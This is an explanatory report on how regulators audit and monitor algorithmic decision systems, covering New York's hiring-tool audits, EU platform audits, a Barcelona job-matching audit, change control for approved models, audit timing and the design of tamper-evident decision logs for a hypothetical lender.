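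Six months before the review came out, the department's commissioner told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not had many complaints. The test calls suggest one reason for the low number of complaints. Another is that applicants can hardly complain about a tool if the employer has not told them it exists. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices, but does not mention tools that discriminate.

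The department told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more help from the technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These were the recommendations most likely to show whether violations were widespread.

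Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. If the city imposed these fines, an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe roughly $180,000 to $550,000.

Since then, the mayor has given the department more money and staff, including a Research and Analytics Division, but there are no new rules on hiring tools. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, though the law firm earns money from companies worried about investigations. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned rules on pedicabs, funeral costs and subscription cancellations but none on hiring algorithms.

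The City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) describes a separate set of proposed laws, under which vendors could sell an AI system in the city only if an outside party had validated it. Neither measure changes what a bias audit must contain.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

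The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a much broader audit duty on fewer companies. Under Article 37, every platform or search engine large enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules must pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. While New York's auditors calculate a set of ratios for one tool, auditors under the Act must judge whether a whole company has met its legal duties, including the duty to assess the risks that its recommender systems create for society.

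The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits require "reasonable assurance", a standard that comes from financial auditing. It means a high level of confidence, though not certainty, that the conclusion is correct. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. A platform that breaks one minor reporting rule therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails most of its duties, and readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell them apart. If auditors can't reach a conclusion on some point, they must explain why.

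Unlike an employer in New York, a platform can't ignore a bad result. If the auditor's opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it has carried them out, or to justify not doing so and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, but may remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

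These audits are difficult mainly because many of the duties have no agreed measure. An auditor can count how many user complaints a platform answered on time, but will find it much harder to conclude with reasonable assurance that the platform assessed its effects on elections or children's mental health diligently enough, because the Act doesn't define how much diligence is enough. Two competent auditors could examine the same risk assessment and disagree, though researchers can at least use the published reasons to challenge their judgements. Financial auditors also make judgements about vague standards, but they have had generations of shared practice and court cases to narrow their disagreements.

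A second doubt is whether the auditor is independent, since the platform chooses and pays it. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years. These rules remove the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the auditor may still want to keep the platform as a client.

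The regulator also has sources of evidence other than the audits. For example, the European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, and that case led to the €120 million fine.

### A public employment agency, from vacancy to shortlist

Under both laws, someone else sets the scope of the auditor's work. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, took a wider scope in an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. One of the agency's services uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform, to match jobseekers with employers.

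The audit covered seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. TalentClue searches the database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

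The audit compared selection rates for every group at every stage and tested whether chance could explain the differences. It repeated the comparison within salary bands, sectors, types of contract and age groups. It also compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force to see which groups were under-represented from the start.

Overall, men and women seemed to do equally well, but more detailed comparisons looked worse. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

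| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, they were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have deleted their records while cleaning the data.

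Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall results, such as New York's law requires, would have cleared this system. That is slightly unfair to New York, whose rule covers the stage where the tool is used, not the whole path from registration to hiring. An auditor there would have compared shortlisting rates and might have noticed some of the gap. But the New York calculations don't separate jobs by salary or contract, or candidates by age, so they would not have shown the pattern in the table.

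Testing TalentClue alone would have missed even more. Such a test could show whether the software returns equally qualified men and women for the same search, but not how the analysts chose the search terms and the shortlists. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency kept no record of which filters the analysts used, which keywords they typed, whom the search left out or why they rejected anyone. The vendor would not tell the agency or the auditors how its matching works.

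The audit could not establish what caused the gap. It could come from the software, the analysts, the candidates or some combination. The audit had no data on skills, qualifications or work experience, and 24% of the records did not state the candidate's gender. The agency may have contributed to the gap by passing over people it considered overqualified. Candidates in most of the higher-education categories were about 40% less likely to be shortlisted than high school graduates, and women outnumbered men in several of those categories. This would still disadvantage women, but it would require a different remedy than if an analyst were filtering by sex.

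The statistical tests probably also overstate how certain the results are. They treat entries as independent, although the same person can be paired with many vacancies, and the audit made so many comparisons that a few would look significant by chance. The mid-salary and full-time gaps are unlikely to disappear after a correction, because both the gaps and the samples are large. The finding on non-binary candidates is much less certain, because it depends on 285 entries.

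The results also varied greatly by year. In 2017 men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, and by 2022 the gap was under 1.3 points. Part of the gap shrank because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, apparently because competition increased. But the gap also shrank relative to the overall rate, from more than a third to about a seventh. Nobody had documented any retraining of the software or any deliberate attempt to treat women more equally.

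## Checking changes after approval

An undocumented change, which may have narrowed the gap in Barcelona, can also make a licence or audit out of date. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that human assessors will not keep up because a modern AI system has probably changed again by the time they finish. This is an exaggeration for a credit-scoring model that a lender retrains four times a year, but someone still has to check each new version.

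### How an approval goes stale

Suppose the regulator licensed the invented lender's system in January. By December, any of these changes could have made the licence out of date.

| What changes | Does the model file change? | Where the regulator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model on recent repayments | Yes | In the file |
| A manager raises the minimum score for a loan | Usually not, because the threshold sits in a separate settings file | In the settings |
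| The lender buys income data from a new supplier | No | In the logged inputs |
| A vendor updates a score that it runs on its own servers | Yes, but the lender doesn't have the file | In the scores for a fixed set of test applications |
| More self-employed people apply | No | In the mix of applicants and, years later, in repayments |

A change in the mix of applicants is easy to overlook because nobody has touched the software. Suppose a model classifies 90% of salaried applicants correctly, but only 70% of self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 88% when one applicant in ten is self-employed, and falls to 82% when four in ten are.

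To decide whether the lender is still running the approved system, the regulator has to compare the software, settings, data sources and applicants in January with those in December. If it finds a difference, it should check whether the approval allowed for that change. If not, it should ask whether the change could affect anything the approval relied on, as a new threshold could but a new font on the application form couldn't. Requiring a new licence for every difference would discourage lenders from fixing faults.

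### Checking that the software is the same

The easiest check uses a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string. If the formula is modern, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

Gambling regulators have used this method for many years. A laboratory tests a slot machine's program and records its fingerprint. An inspector in the casino later computes the fingerprint of the program in the machine and compares the two. The inspector doesn't need to understand the program, and the check takes minutes.

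A matching fingerprint proves that the file the inspector examined is an exact copy of the approved one, but it doesn't cover settings stored outside that file. Some slot machines come with several approved payout rates, and the casino picks one. If the machine stores that choice separately, the program's fingerprint is the same whether the machine pays back 88% or 95% of the money people bet.

The same thing could happen at the lender. If a manager raises the minimum score, the system refuses more people, but the model's fingerprint still matches. The regulator can reduce this risk by also taking fingerprints of the settings, the code that prepares the data and the list of data sources. But that list contains only the suppliers' names, so the broken feed would still pass.

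Fingerprints can also raise false alarms. If an engineer saves the model in a different file format, the fingerprint changes even if every applicant gets the same score as before. And an inspector needs some assurance that the file they are shown is the one used to score applicants.

When the model runs on a vendor's servers, the regulator can compare its outputs with those of a reference copy. The comparison is simple for a credit score, because the same application should always get the same score. An update that changes the scores of 1% of applicants would very probably show up in a test of 300 random applications, though detecting rarer changes takes a larger sample.

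Language models are harder to compare because they can give different answers to the same question. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected several answers to each prompt from a commercial service and from a reference copy, then tested statistically whether the two sets came from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect various alterations. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 had a different distribution of answers from Meta's published version.

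The 11 companies were not necessarily cheating, since a service may compress a model to save money and the compressed version may be good enough for most customers. But a regulator's approval of Meta's version would not cover the version in use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that comparisons based on text alone are unreliable when the alteration is subtle or the service uses the substitute for only some requests. Comparison also requires a reference copy, which the vendor of a closed model may refuse to supply.

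Hardware attestation helps a regulator check what software a distant computer is running. As the software loads, a special chip takes its fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match and nobody has extracted the key, a computer with a genuine chip loaded the approved software, but the lender could still be sending some applications to a different computer.

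Remote attestation, which verifies a system without direct access to it, now has little effect on computing performance. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chips lost 4% to 8% of their throughput when running language models in a protected mode. However, in October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because the operator it wants to check often owns the server. Marino and Lane still describe remote attestation as an open problem.

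A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the approved model. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides its contents, and the vendor can't change them. For each decision, the vendor's computer then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. The regulator can check the proof without seeing the model, and the applicant's data can also stay hidden.

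The difficulty is the amount of computing the proofs require. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, so proving a day's 1,000 decisions would take about seven hours. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported just under 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so the same decisions would take more than ten days. A model that computes a credit score from 15 facts is far smaller than either. The lender could probably prove every decision, and could certainly prove a random sample.

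Even a perfect proof verifies only the calculation. If the committed program includes the threshold, the lender can't change it unnoticed. But the proof is just as valid when a broken data feed omits an applicant's income, because the approved model does give that input a low score.

### Approving future changes in advance

A regulator that can detect changes still has to decide which ones to allow. The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should contain the planned changes, the protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

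One of the agency's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. In its plan, the manufacturer proposes to retrain the software to reduce false alarms and promises that it will still detect nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. If the retrained software passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer may release it. In another scenario, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must make a new submission before it can advertise the feature.

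The invented lender could have a similar plan.

1. **Planned changes.** The lender may retrain the model once a quarter on new repayments, using the same 15 inputs. It may move the minimum score by up to ten points. It may not add inputs or use the score for mortgages.
2. **Test protocol.** The lender keeps a set of recent applications and loans that the developers never see. On this set, a new version must predict repayment almost as well as the original, with a maximum loss of one percentage point. It must also keep the gap between the two groups' approval rates below three points, including the margin of error. If a version fails, the lender records the failure and keeps the old one.
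3. **Impact assessment.** The lender describes what each change could do to each group, separately and in combination. A retrained model might lower group B's approval rate by two points, and a higher minimum score might lower it by another two. Each change would pass alone, but together they would break the three-point limit.

Under this plan, the lender could start using a successful quarterly update the same day. It would need a new approval to score mortgages, and probably also if it made a planned update but changed the definition of a missed repayment during the tests. The FDA gives a similar example of a company that retrains ventilator software as planned but can't use the agreed method to establish the right answers. Under American law, departing from a plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can have it seized.

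Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. This prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each new medical device only has to match an earlier one.

The plan needs a fixed minimum accuracy as well as a comparison with the original model, because the original can become less accurate when the applicants change. In the example with more self-employed applicants, its accuracy has fallen from 88% to 82%. A new version that gets 83% right beats the original on today's applicants but is still well below the 88% the regulator approved.

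A regulator should also limit the number of attempts, because a lender that tests enough bad versions will eventually get one through by luck. The guidance helps by requiring manufacturers to record failures that they can't resolve. But it allows another test if the failure was unrelated to the plan, and the regulator should look closely at how often a firm reaches that conclusion.

These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of them were in radiology. One company has used a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for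 correctly ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in each subgroup.

The European Commission proposed similar plans for EU medical device law in December 2025. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the idea but objects that a plan covers only changes a manufacturer can foresee, which excludes much of what an innovative system might learn. It adds that the American plans are only as flexible as the regulator allows. One author works for Philips, which makes medical devices, so the complaint partly reflects the industry's interests. The complaint is accurate, but restricting changes to foreseeable ones is as much the purpose of the plan as a defect, because a regulator has no way to test changes that nobody can describe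 in advance.

Freyer and colleagues also write that, without such plans, manufacturers often freeze their models after launch because a new assessment costs too much. The frozen models then become less accurate as patients and medical practice change.

### What counts as a new system under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if the same deployer continues to use the system (European Commission, *Article 43*).

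The European Commission's official explanation, *Recital 128*, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. It exempts changes that a system makes as it continues to learn, if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment. An engineer starts the lender's quarterly retraining by hand, so it is not continuous learning in this sense, but the provider could still plan for it in the original assessment.

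This resembles the American plan, except that FDA officials read a manufacturer's plan and can reject it, whereas a credit-scoring provider writes and assesses its own. The provider also decides later whether a change falls within the plan, and carries out any new assessment. A market surveillance authority can disagree, but only if it learns of the change.

The rule can also turn a customer into a provider. Recital 84 (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market. If the invented lender buys a scoring model and retrains it on its own customers' data in a way the vendor had not planned for, the lender could become responsible for the documentation and the conformity assessment. It would need the vendor's training data for both, and may not have it.

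It is less clear whether raising the minimum score is a substantial modification. The Act's definition seems to cover the change if it creates unlawful discrimination or breaks an accuracy requirement, but the lender might not discover either problem until later. The AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question in June 2026, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A change in who applies is not a modification. The provider is supposed to catch the resulting errors through its duty to monitor its product after sale.

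Article 111 creates an odd incentive during the transition. If a private lender is already using a high-risk system when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover that system only if its design later changes significantly. A lender with an old and mediocre model can therefore postpone its obligations by not improving it.

### Why Pre-Cert ended

The FDA had earlier tried to avoid reviewing so many changes by assessing the company instead of the product. Under its Software Precertification programme, or Pre-Cert, a firm with a good record of developing and monitoring software would get a faster review of its devices. The pilot began in July 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. Officials carried out "excellence appraisals" of how the companies worked and looked for measurements that could replace some of the usual paperwork.

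In its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that it could not practically implement the approach under existing law. An American agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more people or companies, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. It also had to limit the formal trial to new kinds of devices going through one review procedure, and few of the companies' products qualified.

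Even if the trial had succeeded, any special rules the agency wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies that had never been appraised. The agency also could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal of extra information, but in forms that officials found hard to combine into a consistent method.

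In its report on the Pre-Cert pilot, the FDA asked for new legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, noted that at least one expert felt vindicated, having warned early on that the agency lacked the legal authority.

The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether good companies make safe updates, but it did show how the form of an appraisal affects its usefulness. When officials tried to use the appraisals in reviews of past applications, a short statement that a company was certified could work, and so could a full report. A summary of intermediate length worked worst because it raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. A regulator that wants to rely on a lender's reputation for careful updates should either accept the assessment's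 result or read the full report.

### When to audit again

A regulator also has to decide when to look for changes that nobody has reported. It could let the licence expire, audit at fixed intervals, choose dates at random or wait for a change. Suppose a fault begins on a random day and auditors can see only the system's current state.

| Timing | Average time to find the fault | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
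| Licence expires after three years | 18 months | Faults can persist for years |
| Audit every quarter on a known date | 46 days | The operator can prepare |
| Four audits a year on average, with every day equally likely | 91 days | Long gaps occur by chance |
| One audit on a random day in each quarter | 53 days | After an audit, the operator is safe until the next quarter |
| Audit after every reported change | Almost none | Misses unreported changes and changes in the applicants |

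Completely random audits take twice as long as regular ones to find an accidental fault, because the dates sometimes cluster and leave long gaps. Their advantage is that the operator can't prepare for them. The regulator can keep most of that advantage by auditing on one random day in each quarter, which finds accidental faults about a week later than fixed dates would.

The best evidence that known dates matter comes from air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors of particle pollution ran only one day in six, on a schedule the authorities published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou examined the other five days using satellite measurements, which covered the same areas whether or not the ground monitors were running. The six-day cycle fell on each day of the week equally often, so weekly traffic patterns could not explain a difference between monitored and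 unmonitored days.

Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap came from brief reductions on monitored days, which were larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped organise the reductions.

The average difference is small, and the study can't show who reduced their emissions in each case. But nobody had to falsify a reading. The monitors worked correctly and still made the air seem cleaner than what people breathed for the rest of the week. In synthetic tests, *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) found that random audit dates are useful only if the regulator keeps them private.

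If a lender keeps complete logs of its algorithmic system, auditors who arrive in December can examine any day since January, so good behaviour on the day of the visit won't hide what the system did on other days. Unannounced visits matter much more for things that logs don't capture, such as whether loan officers actually read the applications they approve.

Auditing after a change focuses effort where the risk is, but depends on the operator to report the change. The regulator can make changes harder to hide by requiring the lender to log the fingerprints of its model and settings with every decision. An unreported update would then appear in the logs as a new fingerprint. To track changes in who applies, the lender could report the mix of salaried and self-employed applicants, and the regulator could schedule an audit if the mix moved outside an agreed range.

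Licence expiry dates are a slow way to catch changes, but they force the operator to seek permission again or stop running the system. Without them, a system can run unchecked indefinitely if the regulator lacks the staff to audit it. The regulator must process renewals on time, or it will face pressure to extend them all.

### Continuous conformity assessment

Continuous auditing repeats the checks automatically while the system runs. *AuditMAI* (2024) found that it was uncertain how to do this for AI because clear standards, requirements and tools were lacking. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since produced a detailed method, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026).

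The operator lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to the system and translates them into measurements with thresholds that a computer can check. For the lender, a ban on discrimination might become "the gap in approval rates stays below three percentage points". Software collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. If the gap reaches four points, the status changes and the lender has to correct the fault. The next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. The operator can run this process for itself, hire an outside assessor or use it to obtain a certificate that the certifier can withdraw.

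ETSI compares this with an ordinary audit, in which people gather evidence for a limited period through interviews, observation and documents, then use their judgement to write a report. Automated checks can run much more often, but they can miss problems that an ordinary audit would find unexpectedly. In Barcelona, the auditors discovered that nobody had recorded which filters the analysts used. A program that measured shortlisting rates could not have reported this unless someone had already thought to look for it.

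An operator could make the test too easy when translating requirements into measurements. The three-point limit is a choice, and some requirements, such as adequate human oversight, have no obvious numerical measure. A regulator should therefore approve the measurements and thresholds before relying on the results. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require its method, though it expects future European standards to require some form of continuous assessment. ETSI has an interest in that prediction because it writes such standards.

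Marino and Lane would automate the repairs too. In their design, an "Inspector" program finds a breach and a "Mechanic" program alters the data, code or model until the Inspector no longer detects the breach. This could correct a fault before it harms many people. But each repair produces a system that differs from the approved one, so the Mechanic would need its own change control plan.

### Automated vehicles after approval

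Regulators of automated vehicles have kept the traditional approval before sale and added checks once the vehicles are in use. A vehicle authority normally approves a type of car after examining its design and testing sample vehicles. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, followed by monitoring and reports on safety-related events once the vehicles are on the road. The United Nations' guidelines for assessing automated driving similarly combine an audit and in-service monitoring with simulation, track tests and tests on public roads.

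Checks after approval are needed largely because testing before launch cannot cover enough miles. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving when Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016) for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. No manufacturer can do that before each launch, but a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover the distance in under seven months.

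Software updates complicate this calculation. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates and to assess whether each one affects the vehicle's approval. Software that matters for approval can carry an identification number, which the manufacturer must change when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the fleet gets new driving software every month, each version drives only about 42 million miles. The authority can reach 275 million only by adding together the miles driven by different versions, which is valid only if those versions drive in much the same way.

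## Designing a live interface for the regulator

Auditors visit on a set date, and vehicle authorities add up miles after people have driven them. With a live interface, a regulator could check the system whenever it wanted. The Data Ethics Commission proposed this in a single clause, so a regulator that wants such an interface to the hypothetical lender has to write the specification itself.

### What to send, and how often

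The lender can send its records to the regulator, or the regulator can fetch them. Sending is safer for the lender, because no outsider needs access to its network, and it leaves the regulator with a copy that the lender can't edit later. But the lender decides what goes into each delivery, and the regulator has to store everything, including records that nobody will read. If the regulator fetches records, they stay with the lender until officials have a question. But the lender sees each question and can guess what officials suspect, and it has had time to alter its records.

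Combining regular reports from a lender with record requests from the regulator works better than using either alone. Each day, the lender sends a few totals and a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the records, but it lets the regulator detect later changes to them. The regulator requests individual records when the totals look unusual or when it wants a random sample.

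The totals can be as simple as daily counts of applications and approvals in each group, four numbers in all. They contain little personal information, and they would show group B's approvals falling from 180 to 165. They would not show that all the missing approvals came from the 60 people whose income data came from a new supplier, unless somebody had thought to split the totals by supplier. Individual records let officials ask questions that nobody foresaw. Splitting the totals ever more finely is a poor substitute, because small categories can reveal what happened to individual people. If only one woman over 60 applied at a village branch on Tuesday and the report shows no approvals in that category, any neighbour who sees the report learns that the lender refused her.

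Real-time data would add little in this case. Group B supplies about 12 applications an hour, far too few to reveal a five-point drop. A nightly batch delays the regulator by a day at most, which means 15 more wrongful refusals, and the lender can invite those people back. Minute-by-minute data are worth paying for when harm is quick and irreversible, as with automated cars, and when someone is ready to respond at any hour. The lender could remove embarrassing records before each nightly batch, but an hourly fingerprint of the records would limit that without any personal data leaving the lender.

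### Testing the system and stopping it

A read-only interface shows officials what happened to real applicants. If it also accepts test cases, they can submit the same fictitious applications every month to see whether any score has changed, or submit pairs that differ in one detail to see whether that detail affects the score.

The lender's system has to treat these cases like real ones. If they arrive through a separate channel, software can detect them, as Volkswagen's detected the emissions test. If they come in through the ordinary website, the lender may pay out loans to people who don't exist. The regulator could prevent this by naming the fictitious applicants after the decision but before any payment, so that the lender can cancel the loans and leave them out of its statistics. The income-data supplier also has no record of these applicants, so either the supplier has to create one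 or officials have to type in the income themselves. If officials type it in, the test bypasses the broken feed and misses the fault.

The last choice is whether officials may only observe the system or may also stop it. For this lender, a remote stop button would be a mistake, even though it would save time in an emergency. If loan officers can't take over, stopping the system for a day delays 1,000 decisions, about 600 of them approvals, to prevent 15 wrongful refusals. A thief with an official's password could also halt lending at every connected bank. Software that stopped the system automatically would raise the Data Ethics Commission's ethical concerns about "total" automated enforcement of the law. The Commission wanted a human to be able to override such enforcement in a specific case.

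The AI Act leaves the stop button with the operator. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. A regulator has a better case for its own stop button when harm is irreversible and the operator may react too slowly. But it would have to know that stopping is safe, because a halt can itself create danger, as when an automated car stops in the middle of a tunnel.

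### One record for each decision

The access clause in the lender's licence lists what the lender must record. The layout below turns that list into fields, using one refused applicant as the example.

| Field | Example | What officials can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48,213 | Whether somebody removed a record |
| Case number | L-77120 | Whether the record matches a letter, payment or complaint |
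| Times of application and decision | 3 November, 10:42:07 and 10:42:09 | When a fault began and whom it affected |
| Fingerprints of the model and settings | 9f3c… and 41be… | Whether the approved version made the decision |
| Inputs as received, with their sources | Income: missing, supplier 2 | Whether a feed failed, and whether the model gives the same score again |
| Score | 612 | Whether applicants' scores have changed |
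| Threshold | 620 | Whether the lender has made loans harder to get |
| System's decision | Refuse | Whether the system applied its own threshold |
| Human override | None | How often employees depart from the score |
| Later outcome | Complaint, 20 November | Whether the decision turned out to be right |

The applicant's group stays in its separate file, without which nobody can compare groups A and B at all.

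The threshold is the easiest field to leave out of the log, because the lender's staff all know what it is. Suppose group B's approval rate falls and the log contains only scores and decisions. It shows that an applicant with 612 points got a loan in January and another with the same score was refused in November. Officials can infer that something changed but can't tell whether a manager raised the threshold from 600 to 620 or the software misapplied the old one.

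The lender could reveal less by sending a fingerprint of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. If it later hands over the inputs, officials can confirm that they are the ones it recorded. But the fingerprint alone would not show that the income was missing. It can also reveal the inputs. If it covers only a monthly income below €10,000, rounded down to the nearest €100, there are 100 possible values, and anyone can compute the fingerprint of each and look for the match. To prevent this, the lender attaches a long random number to the inputs before taking the fingerprint, and reveals that number only when officials fetch the record.

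Because outcomes arrive later, the lender should add them as new records under the old case number. If it were allowed to reopen old records to fill in a repayment, it could also change other fields.

This layout suits credit scoring, which produces one decision per case, but not an AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when people asked, and the machine lost money. No single output explained the loss, so a supervisor would have needed a record of each action.

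*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post by a user of the European Commission's Futurium forum, calls for this. In its example, an agent may have permission to read, export and delete data. Each step can look harmless on its own, but the sequence is a typical way of stealing data. The record of an action would contain the agent's identity, the evidence about the risk, and whether the software allowed the action, blocked it or passed it to a human. The post promotes an open-source tool for keeping such records, so its author isn't neutral, but the example is good.

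Another user, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more basic question was why anyone had given the agent all three permissions together. Wehrung also thought that escalating every action would amount to permanent suspicion, since nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post, answered that banks already score every transaction automatically and show people only a small fraction. This addresses the fear of constant interruption but not Wehrung's question about permissions, which a regulator should ask before granting a licence.

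### Making records hard to alter or omit

The lender writes its own log, which may one day be used as evidence against it. Four methods make tampering harder, and each compensates for a weakness in the others.

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect tampering with the log. The system gives each application the next number as soon as it arrives. If somebody deletes record 48,213, the log jumps from 48,212 to 48,214. But there is no gap if they also renumber the later records, or if they edit a record instead of deleting it.

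Chained fingerprints can reveal changes inside a record. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so if an employee changes record 500 from "refuse" to "approve", its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 501. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends such chains as a way to expose tampering without relying on a trusted third party. This works if the person tampering can alter only part of the log, but the lender itself can change record 500 and then recompute every later fingerprint. An ordinary computer would need a few seconds to do this for 200 days of records.

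Outside timestamps close this loophole. Each hour, the lender sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator or an independent service, which stores it with the time. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier records, so if the lender later rewrites record 500, the recomputed chain will no longer match the stored fingerprint. The lender can still alter decisions made since the last timestamp without being detected, which is about 42 decisions with hourly timestamps.

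None of these methods can detect an application that never entered the log. To find one, officials have to compare the log with counts that the lender doesn't control. Suppose the lender looks up every applicant once at a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts. If the bureau billed it for 1,000 lookups made on Monday and the log contains 950 applications for that day, 50 are missing. Bank payments can reveal loans with no logged approval, but not hidden refusals, because a refused applicant receives no payment. Complaints can reveal some hidden refusals, but not every refused applicant complains. If the lender's website turns people away before the lookup, they may appear in none of these counts.

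| What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| An employee deletes record 500 and leaves the rest alone | The gap in the sequence numbers |
| An employee changes the decision in record 500 | The fingerprint in record 501 |
| The lender changes record 500 and rebuilds the chain | The outside timestamp |
| The lender leaves 50 applications out of the log | The credit bureau's count |
| The software records a human review that never took place | None of the four methods |

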